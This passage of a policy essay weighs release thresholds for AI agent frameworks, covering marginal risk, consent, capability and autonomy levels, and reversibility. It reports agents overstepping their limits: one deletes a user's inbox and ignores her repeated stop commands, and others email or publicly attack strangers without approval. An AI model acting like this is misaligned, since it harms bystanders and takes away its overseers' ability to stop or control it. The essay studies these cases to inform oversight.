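President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, but developers kept using the comparison. That August, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight models since GPT-2 in 2019. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of what a malicious user could turn them into, compared them with existing open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2, and with closed models. OpenAI gave the added danger more weight than in its earlier releases because it could not effectively intervene after release.

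The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, gives the method weaker support. It presents marginal risk as "one approach" to open weights and warns that a release's effect on later harm is complex to estimate and depends on context. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists the added risk of open models over closed ones as unclear.

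The test was still in use in November 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) bases the scrutiny before a release on how the model compares with the best closed ones. A model that exceeds them gets the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models and so has a stake in the rules. Tse, Galeev and colleagues nevertheless concede that most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against a baseline. Nearly three years after Kapoor and colleagues set out their steps, developers accept the need for this comparison more readily than they carry it out.

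Tse and colleagues also make the limit depend on who is affected, by comparing the exposure a release creates with society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with good defences but unacceptable in one without them. This is awkward for anything published on the internet, because the developer can't choose which country receives it.

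### A baseline that rises with every release

These documents are about models, and an agent framework is only the software around a model, but the same comparison is easy to apply to frameworks. For Autark, the result depends heavily on the baseline. When the Austrian student released it in November 2026, OpenClaw had been freely available for a year. Anyone who wanted to run an unsupervised agent could already do so, which makes Autark's added risk look slight. Compared with October 2025, before either existed, the two together look like a large change.

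*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* examines the choice of baseline in the policies of large AI developers. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous one. Each new model can then look safe compared with the last, even as the total danger becomes unacceptable. The policies did not consistently state which baseline the developer used.

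Suppose a rule lets each release add up to 5% to the existing risk. After twenty releases at the limit, the risk is 2.7 times its original level, and after fifty it is more than eleven times. A developer whose product would add 20% at once can also stay within the rule by publishing it in four stages. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects that small increases add up, and gives the example of ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month, for a total increase of about 10%.

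Competition makes the problem worse. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. A company with such a policy may relax its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker safeguards, so the least careful developer can set the standard for the others. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

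Developers can reasonably reply that if a stranger will receive the same email whichever framework the operator uses, withholding one framework means its users lose something and the stranger gains nothing. Anthropic argued similarly, in the policy that Williams and colleagues examined, that any further risk from its own work would be small if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's policy required it to announce any change to its safeguards made for this reason and to keep them stronger than the other developer's.

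A commenter on the LessWrong post supported the reply with a calculation about a much larger danger. In the commenter's scenario, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has only a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3%, but with two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The commenter still called the scenario terrible. Most of the danger comes from the first developer, and a test applied only to the third will miss it.

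This arithmetic works because a disaster of that kind can happen only once. The harm from unwanted emails adds up, since the hundredth takes as long to read as the first. Williams and colleagues similarly expect accidents to increase with the number of people exposed. They also doubt that one product simply replaces another. For the total risk of misuse to stay the same, people would have to know about the more dangerous product, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two together.

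It is doubtful that agent frameworks meet those conditions. Autark does organising that earlier agents left to the user, so some of its operators presumably would never have managed with OpenClaw. Their agents add to the number of strangers contacted. A fair calculation would count the operators who merely changed frameworks in Autark's favour and the new ones against it.

A fixed baseline would prevent the slow rise, because every release would count against the same starting point. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers such standards consistent but worries that they could hold a developer back while others proceed with weaker safeguards. It says a moving baseline is liable to "risk creep" and does not choose between the two. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects to a release test that rests on "a moving target" and has no outside oversight. Tse and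 colleagues suggest a compromise, in which developers periodically review whether the accumulated trend should change the threshold.

With a fixed total, though, early releases could use up the allowance. OpenClaw might leave none for Autark, even if Autark were the safer program. Fishing quotas raise the same problem, and governments handle it by dividing up the catch and counting the fish, but nobody is counting the emails these programs send.

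### GPT-4chan

The main defence of an experiment that angered much of the AI research community in 2022 was also a comparison with what already existed. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a large YouTube following, trained a language model on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where racist and antisemitic abuse is routine. *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) puts the training material at 134.5 million posts. Kilcher then had bots posing as people post the model's output on the board.

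Andrey Kurenkov told the story in *Lessons from the GPT-4Chan Controversy*, an article for The Gradient, an online magazine he co-founded. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts over a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours. Many users were confused at first, but the posts came so often that they became convinced a bot was writing them. Kilcher recorded the exchanges and offered the data to AI researchers who contacted him.

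On 3 June 2022 he released a video about the project. He also published the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and released the code to run it on a server. He did not release the code for the posting bots. People downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face removed it, and several of them posted copies elsewhere.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, wrote that the experiment would never pass a human research ethics board. Another researcher, Anna Rogers, pointed out that human subjects had read the posts, regardless of how they were generated, and compared the effect on mental health to passive smoking. Kilcher replied on 6 June that he had asked twice for a concrete instance of harm, or even a likely one that older models such as GPT-2 couldn't have caused. This was in effect a demand for evidence of marginal risk. He also told The Verge that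 the project was a prank, and that the worst effect on the board's users was that they wondered why somebody from the Seychelles was posting in every thread.

Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University circulated an open letter on 21 June condemning the deployment. It had 360 signatures by 5 July, including Kurenkov's. The signatories accepted that somebody might have a good reason to train a model on toxic speech, for example to detect it, but they objected to deploying the bot to post hateful comments without identifying it as a bot. Kilcher had demanded an instance of harm two weeks before the letter, so he wasn't responding to it, but his demand would have been a poor response.

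Kilcher's two acts rank differently by harm than by consent. The posting was plainly wrong by the standard of consent. The bots deceived the board's users and Kilcher recorded their responses, so he contacted and studied people who had no chance to agree. The harm is harder to establish, because the board was already full of bots and abuse. Kurenkov thought the posts had slightly reinforced the users' views.

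Under a harm test, publishing the model is the more serious matter. It saved work for anyone who wanted a bot to harass a particular person or group, even though the file on Hugging Face contacted nobody itself. Kurenkov compared Kilcher's defence to releasing a malware kit and observing, days later, that no harm had yet been demonstrated. He granted that the model could help researchers detect hate speech. But Kilcher could have given it to them on request, as he did with the records of the posts.

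Much of the quarrel was about who had to prove what. Kilcher expected his critics to identify someone he had harmed, while they expected him to have weighed the dangers before he acted. When evidence is this thin, the side without the burden of proof wins by default. Under the NTIA report two years later, uncertain evidence likewise left developers free to publish. But nobody needed research to establish whether the users of /pol/ had agreed to Kilcher's experiment. A test of consent is therefore much easier to apply than a test of harm, at least for deployments that have already happened.

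### Ten hours or a million

A harm test can also lead the operator and the developer to different conclusions. Suppose an agent sends 300 unwanted emails, about as many as AI Village's agents attempted, and that each one arrives and takes two minutes of its recipient's time. Together, the recipients lose ten hours. If the operator learns something useful, the experiment may justify that lost time. A limit designed to catch serious damage would allow it.

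If 100,000 operators do the same, their agents send 30 million emails and use up a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work.

The size of the total doesn't by itself show that any operator did wrong. Benefits add up too, and if each experiment were worth more than the ten hours its recipients lose, all of them together would be worth more than the million hours lost in total. But the experiments are likely to lose value as more people repeat them. After the first person discovers that agents pester charities, the hundred-thousandth operator learns nothing new by repeating the experiment, yet still takes two minutes from each of 300 recipients. An experiment that was justified when one person ran it can therefore stop being justified once many people copy it.

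A limit on damage has a different weakness. If it applies to each operator separately, all 100,000 operators comply and strangers still lose the million hours. If it applies to the total, no operator can tell from the ten hours they are responsible for whether the limit has been reached.

The developer's position is different because one decision to publish affects all those operators. A million hours could count against the release even though ten hours would never count against a single experiment. Under the marginal-risk test, the developer may subtract the harm that would have happened without the framework. If nine in ten of the operators would have used a rival program in the same way, the framework adds 100,000 hours. Before the release, the developer would have to guess that proportion, the number of operators, and what their agents will do.

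The total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A million hours could mean two minutes for each of 30 million people, most of whom would soon forget it, or ten hours for each of 100,000 volunteer maintainers, some of whom might give up their projects. A harm threshold that only adds up hours treats these cases as the same. It would need a second limit, on the harm to any one person, to distinguish them.

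### Passengers and people on the ground

American rules for commercial spaceflight have both kinds of limit, and they treat people who have agreed to the danger separately from those who have not. A passenger may fly on a rocket the government has not certified as safe if the company explains the risks in writing, including the lack of certification, and the passenger consents in writing. Since 2004 Congress has largely prevented the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from regulating the safety of those on board, so an informed passenger can accept a very high risk.

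Numerical limits, rather than signed consent, protect people on the ground from launches. The US federal regulation *§ 450.101 Safety criteria* (eCFR, as of 13 August 2026) allows a launch only if the expected number of casualties among the public is no more than 1 × 10⁻⁴, which is an average of one casualty per 10,000 launches. No individual member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in any launch. If 100 people each bear that maximum individual risk, the expected number of casualties reaches the first limit, so if more people are exposed, their average risk has to be lower.

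For people who work at or beside the launch site but have no part in the launch, the rule allows twice the expected casualties and ten times the individual risk that it allows for the public. The company must also guard against rare disasters, for example with a system that can end a flight that goes wrong, and tell the public where dangerous debris from a normal flight is likely to land. The company does not need permission from the people under the flight path.

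This arrangement still gives consent a role but avoids the paralysis that a universal right to refuse would cause. A similar rule for agents would let operators run almost any experiment among informed volunteers but strictly limit the burden on everyone else. For example, a hobbyist could test a reckless agent in a chat group whose members had all agreed to it, but the agent could write to outsiders only within narrow limits.

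The rule has worked partly because there are few rocket launches. Its limits apply to each launch, not to the year's total. With 200 launches a year, each at the collective limit, the public could expect one casualty every fifty years. With 100,000, it could expect ten casualties a year, and the limit per launch would be much less reassuring. So many people have copied OpenClaw that agents are already closer to the second situation.

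A launch company must also support its figures with accurate data and a statistically valid analysis before it flies. Engineers can model debris and populations, and a casualty is fairly easy to recognise. An operator has no comparable way to calculate the chance that an agent will publish an attack on a volunteer. There is also no agreed way to weigh a lost hour against a damaged reputation.

The spaceflight rule also covers only people who are put at risk, not people who are used. A rocket company would prefer to have no one under the flight path. A cap on harm therefore doesn't answer someone who objects to being made part of an operator's experiment.

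Drone rules show how a regulator can limit danger to bystanders without requiring a new calculation for each flight. Section 107.39 of the FAA's regulations, as revised in 2021, allows a small drone to fly over a person who is directly participating in the operation, or who is under a roof or inside a parked vehicle that gives reasonable protection. Direct participation means helping to operate the drone, so a spectator's consent isn't enough. To fly over anyone else, the drone must belong to one of four categories.

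The lightest category covers drones of up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) with no exposed rotating parts that could cut skin. The next two limit how badly a drone would injure someone it hit. The injury can be no worse than that from a rigid object carrying 11 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 joules) in one category and 25 foot-pounds (about 34 joules) in the other. Drones in the 25 foot-pound category may not fly over open-air crowds. They may fly over people only at a closed site where everyone has had notice, or if they don't linger above anyone who isn't taking part. The fourth category is for drones with an airworthiness certificate.

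The pilot of a light drone can check whether it meets the rules by weighing it and looking at its propellers, without estimating the probability of a crash. The developer of an agent framework could adopt a similarly simple rule, such as a built-in limit on how many new people an agent may write to in a day. A limit of ten would be enough to find someone who repairs accordions, and it would have stopped the 300-email campaign on its first morning. Unlike a drone's weight, though, this limit is easy to change. Anyone who downloads an open framework can raise it to ten thousand by editing a text file.

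## Would a limit on capability be a better line?

Under a capability threshold, the developer names a dangerous ability, such as breaking into company networks, and tests for it before release. If the ability appears, the developer holds the system back or adds safeguards. The developer doesn't have to find the strangers who might be affected, which a consent rule requires, or guess how many people will misuse the system, which a harm threshold requires.

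### From GPT-2 to the policies of 2026

OpenAI made an early attempt to limit release by capability in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several fluent paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. The delay gave researchers time to look for misuse, and OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of any. By then, two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy of the full model. OpenAI also had not specified in advance what result would keep GPT-2 private.

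Large developers have since written their thresholds down in documents they call safety frameworks, which are company policies and have nothing to do with agent frameworks. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared those of three companies, in versions up to April 2026:

| Ability | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No threshold since February 2026 | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably defended targets, or the discovery and use of flaws. Critical: does this against hardened targets without human help |
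| Biological and chemical weapons | Lower: significant help for people with basic technical training. Upper: significant help for expert teams towards weapons far worse than past catastrophes | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to add severe expected harm | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a dangerous new one, or does all the engineering itself |
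| Speeding up AI research | Twice the expected rate of progress | Progress "substantially" faster than in the past | A generation's improvement in a fifth of the time, for several months |

The differences have practical effects. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classed the model as High, added safeguards and started a Trusted Access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so it didn't require Anthropic to take precautions in response, though the company could still choose to.

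A written threshold can also be too vague to apply. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed even the lower of its two weapons thresholds. It added that the wording of the upper threshold, read literally, already covered "many models". Anthropic thought this literal reading missed the risk it had in mind, and expected to revise the text.

The European Union's AI Act avoids such arguments by measuring the computation used to train a model. Under the rule, as quoted in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of calculation). The provider must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks (large-scale harms that could spread through society) and can't rely on the Act's exemption for open-source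 models. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (word fragments), then by six. By this estimate, Meta's open model Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens, used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations and falls under the rule.

A regulator can calculate a model's training computation before anybody tests the model, but this figure is a poor proxy for what an agent can do. As Osogami points out, much of the reasoning ability of recent agents comes from computation during use. An agent framework involves no training, so its own training computation is zero.

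### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that all developers share and outsiders can check. For cyberattacks, they begin with expected harm. They multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance that each succeeds and the cost when it does, then add up the results for ten kinds of attack. Cybercrime without AI's help costs the world an estimated $500 billion a year, though the true figure could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion. A model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion if anyone could use it through a public API, a connection to the developer's servers.

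The form of release then multiplies this figure by a factor. The factor is 1 for public access through an API. It is 2 for open weights, because users can copy the model, remove its safety training and build it into autonomous tools. Extra safety filters lower the factor to between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the attacker's skill. Limiting access to vetted customers lowers it to between 0.001 and 0.09, again depending on skill, because a government's hackers can pose as a legitimate customer more easily than a petty swindler can. The factor is almost zero for use inside the company. The added harm is $135.8 billion with open weights and $0.32 billion with vetted customers.

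The order of these factors is plausible, but the numbers are guesses, which Anterola and colleagues call "uncited author priors". They make strong claims only about public access, where every estimate exceeds their reference of $1 billion a year. The scale is also awkward to apply to an agent framework, because one operator may connect OpenClaw to a hosted model, with a factor of 1, and another may connect the same code to a downloaded model, with a factor of 2.

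Their proposed minimum doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes the 32-step attack at all on a fixed budget of 100 million tokens. To prevent one lucky run from triggering the rule, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering the rule in ten trials and a 79% chance in thirty, so whoever sets the number of trials has a lot of influence over the result.

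A bigger difficulty is that most of the estimated harm comes from phishing, business email scams and common malware. About $49.9 billion of the $67.9 billion would remain even if the model never completed the attack. By the paper's arithmetic, a model below the minimum could therefore still cause about fifty times the $1 billion reference. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that a test for a spectacular ability can miss most of the damage when ordinary abilities are in wide use.

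For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues propose no working minimum, because no existing test is hard enough, independently validated and broad enough to cover the whole path to an attack. For AI research, their minimum is progress at five times the past trend for at least three months. They chose it because it produces as much extra progress as Anthropic's threshold, which is double the past trend for a year. Both add one extra year of progress.

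The two rules can still give different answers. If capabilities kept advancing at twice their earlier rate, they would cross Anthropic's line but never the proposed one. Current estimates are close to that case. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

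### A framework that improves after release

All these thresholds concern models. Autark had little capability of its own to test when the student released it, because most of what an agent can do comes from the model its operator connects. Someone who never updates their copy of Autark can still connect it to next year's model.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. If that pace continues, a copy of Autark downloaded in November 2026 will be able to handle tasks ten times as long after one year and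 a hundred times as long after two, without any change to its code. If a developer tested a framework at release and left a fourfold margin of safety, that margin would be gone in just over seven months.

A tenfold increase in task length doesn't mean a tenfold increase in danger to strangers, though. The tasks are mostly software work, and METR cautioned in January 2026 that those in its earlier suite were self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts months requires collaboration. Succeeding half the time is also a low standard for an agent that nobody supervises. METR estimated that measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. On work that needs judgement, Faisal reports that no model met the standard. The agents that turned Heifer International's refusal into an endorsement lacked judgement rather than the ability to complete long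 tasks.

Greater ability still matters to third parties, because some of their defences work only against weak agents. Captchas on four Mastodon servers stopped the agent that had $4.75, but a better model might get past them. The same framework could then reach people it couldn't reach at release.

A framework contributes some ability too, since it determines how long a model keeps working. In the 32-step network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues therefore fix the budget and the surrounding software as part of the test. A framework that keeps a model running overnight adds ability that a chat window doesn't, but how much depends on the model and the task.

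A developer could test a framework with the strongest model available and allow it to run only with models that had passed. This might work in a closed product, but an operator of an open framework can delete the list of approved models. The companies that supply models are better able to enforce a limit, at least for models on their own servers, because they can test each model before release and refuse dangerous requests from any framework that connects to it.

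### Autonomy as the threshold

A framework's developer does have some say over autonomy, and a threshold could be set there. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user. They treat it as a design choice, separate from capability. A program that can only do sums but runs all day unattended is highly autonomous, and a brilliant one that asks before every step is not. Their scale has five levels:

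1. The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. The user and the agent share the planning and the work, and the user can take over at any time.
3. The agent takes the lead but consults the user about preferences and expert questions.
4. The agent asks only when it is stuck or before actions that need approval.
5. The agent decides everything. The user can read a log and press an emergency off-switch.

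*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting the agents that companies build for themselves, uses the scale and requires stricter controls at higher levels.

OpenClaw's default instructions put it at about level 4 for email, since the agent drafts a message and waits for approval. If the operator deletes the "Ask first" line, it is close to level 5. Autark starts close to level 5 because nobody has to approve risky operations. A ban on publishing anything that *could* run at level 5 would cover both programs and almost any other open framework whose users can edit it, while a ban on level 5 as the default would cover only Autark. The second rule is rather attractive because the developer can comply with it, outsiders can check it by installing the program, and it would affect the many operators who never change a setting.

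Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would apply to a particular model, set of prompts and tools, and environment, and the developer would have to renew it when any of these changed. That suits a company selling one finished agent. But an OpenClaw operator can change the model and tools in an afternoon, and the agent can edit its own instruction files, so a certificate could lapse without anybody noticing.

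An agent's level is also hard to measure. Feng and colleagues propose running the agent on a set of tasks with no help, then gradually adding human involvement until it succeeds often enough. The least involvement it needs determines its level. But this partly measures competence. The agent with $4.75 worked alone for twenty hours and earned nothing. It might need a lot of help to pass, and so get a low rating, even though its operator had left it entirely unsupervised.

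Other scales would produce different bans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) observes that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own, and placed them at only level 2 on Mirsky's scale of 0 to 5. To reach level 3, an agent must recognise when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. A ban on level 3 and above would therefore forbid agents that can do this while allowing those that carry on with tasks beyond their ability.

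Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a stricter limit. They rank agents by how much control people give up, from programs in which the model's output changes nothing to ones in which the model writes and runs new code. They call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run code beyond limits set in advance. They examine how greater autonomy affects fourteen values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. They find that it increases some benefits, such as the help an agent can give, but also increases the risks to safety, security and privacy. An agent that writes its own code might also bypass the limits people set for it. They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and recommend agents that leave people some control.

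Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. The example is a good argument for human checks on decisions that could start a war, but a weaker one for checks on low-stakes agents, such as one that sorts photographs.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it would help scientists understand human intelligence, or that a very general AI would have to be autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues reply that even such an AI should leave people some control. Feng and colleagues make a narrower case for their own level 5. They think it may be justified when human intervention would make the work worse, or when the agent runs in a closed environment and can't affect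 the outside world. The closed environment is the important exception for third parties, however autonomous the agent is.

The definition also fits the known incidents badly. AI Village's agent wrote to Pike by typing into a web page and clicking Send. This required no new code, so an agent at a level that Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues would permit could have done the same. The ban might cover a programmer's assistant that writes and runs code under loose limits, even if it never contacts a stranger. Researchers don't agree on whether fully autonomous agents exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes them as not yet in operation, but Autark's agents already run commands and install software without anyone's approval.

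Osogami would limit how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that sequences of up to 99 actions carry very low risk, agents may try 100, and the limit rises step by step. A framework can count actions easily. But Osogami is concerned with human extinction and assumes that developers can exclude harmful single actions beforehand. Sending an email is a single action, and whether it is welcome depends on the recipient, whom a developer can't know in advance.

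### Can the person in the loop keep up?

Every autonomy limit below level 5 relies on a person paying attention. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt that people can do this for long. Someone who has to approve one request after another stops reading them closely. An agent's plans, tool calls and results also arrive faster than a person can review them, and people who delegate a task for long enough lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake. Two of the three also worked on the 2025 paper, and these doubts complicate their earlier advice. All three still want human oversight, but with pauses at chosen points, rotating supervisors, and training to recognise fatigue.

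*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain. It recommends concentrating human oversight on risky or sensitive actions, and relaxing it only after an agent has proved reliable. A hobbyist has no colleague to share the work of approving actions, so a framework used at home would probably help more by asking rarely, but always before the agent first writes to someone new, than by asking about every file.

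### Tests before release, and the abilities they miss

The main advantage of a capability test is that a developer can run it before anyone outside is involved. The student behind Autark did something close to this in a prepared environment, and the test gave a warning, without a real victim, of what the program could do on a real computer. A developer could also build a simulated internet, with invented charities and maintainers, and see what an agent does there. The simulation has to be truly isolated, since agents in the AI Security Institute's tests acted on real outsiders.

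But the known cases of unwanted contact involved almost none of the abilities in the laboratories' policies. The note to Pike and the article about Shambaugh required little more than using the web and writing fluent prose. The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation came closest to a cyberattack, but a gym's booking site is not a well-defended target. A threshold low enough to catch these cases would prohibit every model that can write an email.

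Such abilities have been available for years. Kilcher's forum bots of 2022 ran on a version of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. By the usual estimate, training GPT-J on about 400 billion tokens took 1.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/700 of the EU's limit.

Ability also doesn't explain why some agents contact strangers and others don't. The models in AI Village could all send email, but when given the same goals, some attempted far more messages than others. A capability test is designed to find the most a system can do, so it would have given them all the same result despite this difference in what they tended to do.

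A developer could test for that tendency, for example by giving the agent a mailbox, a directory of invented people and the goal of making a game popular, then counting how many of those people it writes to without asking the operator. Unlike the laboratories' tests, this would measure something that strangers have complained about. The result would hold only for the model and instructions tested, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each new model, and an operator could still make the agent pushier by editing SOUL.md.

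## Would a test of reversibility be a better line?

A capability test can miss behaviour that strangers later complain about, and a developer who learns this after publishing may want to withdraw the framework. A reversibility threshold permits a release or an agent's action only if somebody could undo it. The developer has to know whether anyone could repair the damage, but doesn't have to estimate how much there will be, as a harm threshold requires.

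### The release and the act

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that once people can download a model's weights, nobody can roll back all the copies. The developer can publish a fix but can't make anybody install it, whereas a company that hosts a closed model can fix it for every user at once. The same is true of agent frameworks. If OpenClaw's foundation deleted the original, the agents running on other people's copies would keep running.

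Model providers can still partly shut down a framework by refusing to serve it. According to Antipov, Autark sends its work to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, and at release nobody had confirmed that it worked with a model on the operator's own computer. But an operator who can switch to a downloaded model escapes this control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones.

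Taken literally, a reversibility threshold would forbid every open release, even of harmless software such as a calculator. It makes sense only when combined with an estimate of what could go wrong. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a proposal about open weights, recommends tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular context, giving developers options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

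An agent's actions need a separate test. The developer can't recall an open program that tidies one folder and keeps a backup, but its operator can undo everything it does. In AI Village, Sage controlled its agents and could have shut them down at any moment, but it couldn't unsend an email. Likewise, deleting the article about Shambaugh would have removed it from the agent's blog, but people who had read it would still have remembered it.

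### Stopping and undoing

Autark's emergency command halts its agents but, as Antipov points out, doesn't restore deleted files or recall sent emails. The command is still worth having, since halting an agent after ten emails prevents it from sending the next 290. But it only limits the damage, and only if a person notices in time and the agent stops.

In February 2026, Meta safety director Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent began deleting her inbox, and she couldn't stop it remotely. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to fill the model's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. OpenClaw then compressed the earlier part of the session to make room, a step called compaction, and by Yue's account the agent lost her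 instruction to wait.

A screenshot reproduced by Willison (2026) shows that Yue then sent four messages in about three minutes, beginning with a question about what the agent was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one it had labelled a "nuclear option" to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. It stopped only when she killed its processes on the Mac mini that hosted it. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

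The deletion may well have been reversible, because the account was on Gmail and the command referred to trashing the emails. According to Google's *Delete or recover Gmail messages*, users have 30 days to recover a message from the trash unless they have deleted it permanently. Yue could probably undo much of what the agent did, even though she couldn't stop it from her phone. Sage could stop its agents but couldn't undo the note to Pike. A test that looked only for a working off-switch would pass AI Village and fail Yue's agent, although only AI Village had bothered strangers.

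Windows Central reports that the agent later apologised and saved a rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get approval before acting. That rule could get lost just as the first instruction did. To stop an agent reliably, the framework has to end the process itself instead of adding the word "stop" to the model's prompt.

### Which actions can an agent take back?

Researchers have started building undo functions for agents, using ideas from database software, which must reverse the finished steps of a job that fails halfway. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's knowledge from its changes to the outside world, because resetting one does not reset the other. Wiping MJ Rathbun's memory, for example, would have left its article online.

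An undo usually has to be prepared before the action. *CoAgent* (2026) gives the example of deleting a database, which also destroys the information needed to rebuild it. Each tool in that system therefore has one part that saves what the undo will need, one that performs the action, and one that can reverse it. *CoAgent* treats sending outside mail and making payments as irreversible. The system holds such actions back until every agent ahead in the queue has finished, so that nothing those agents do can make the email or payment a mistake.

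Such functions are still rare. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, found some way of rolling back a mistake in 27 of 435 works, or about 6%. Most existing ones repair the agent's own records or a half-finished task, and fewer reverse an effect on the outside world.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes and attach a default rule to each:

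| Class | What recovery takes | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| Restorable | The agent can put back a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
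| Hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Never act alone |

Sending content to outsiders is irreversible on this scale, even if the sender later deletes the message. The rule resembles OpenClaw's "Ask first" line, but a separate program enforces it, so compaction can't erase it. The rule also treats an enquiry to an accordion repairer the same as an attack on a volunteer, since nobody can unsend either. Waghmare and Sufi accept that their classes can't replace a judgement of how serious an action is.

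They applied the scale to 536 tools that agents use. Of the 203 that change anything, they labelled 115 irreversible. They drafted these labels with AI assistance, and the labels are shaky. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and 67 were higher. Some of the disagreement was about whether an outsider might see a change, which is what matters to third parties.

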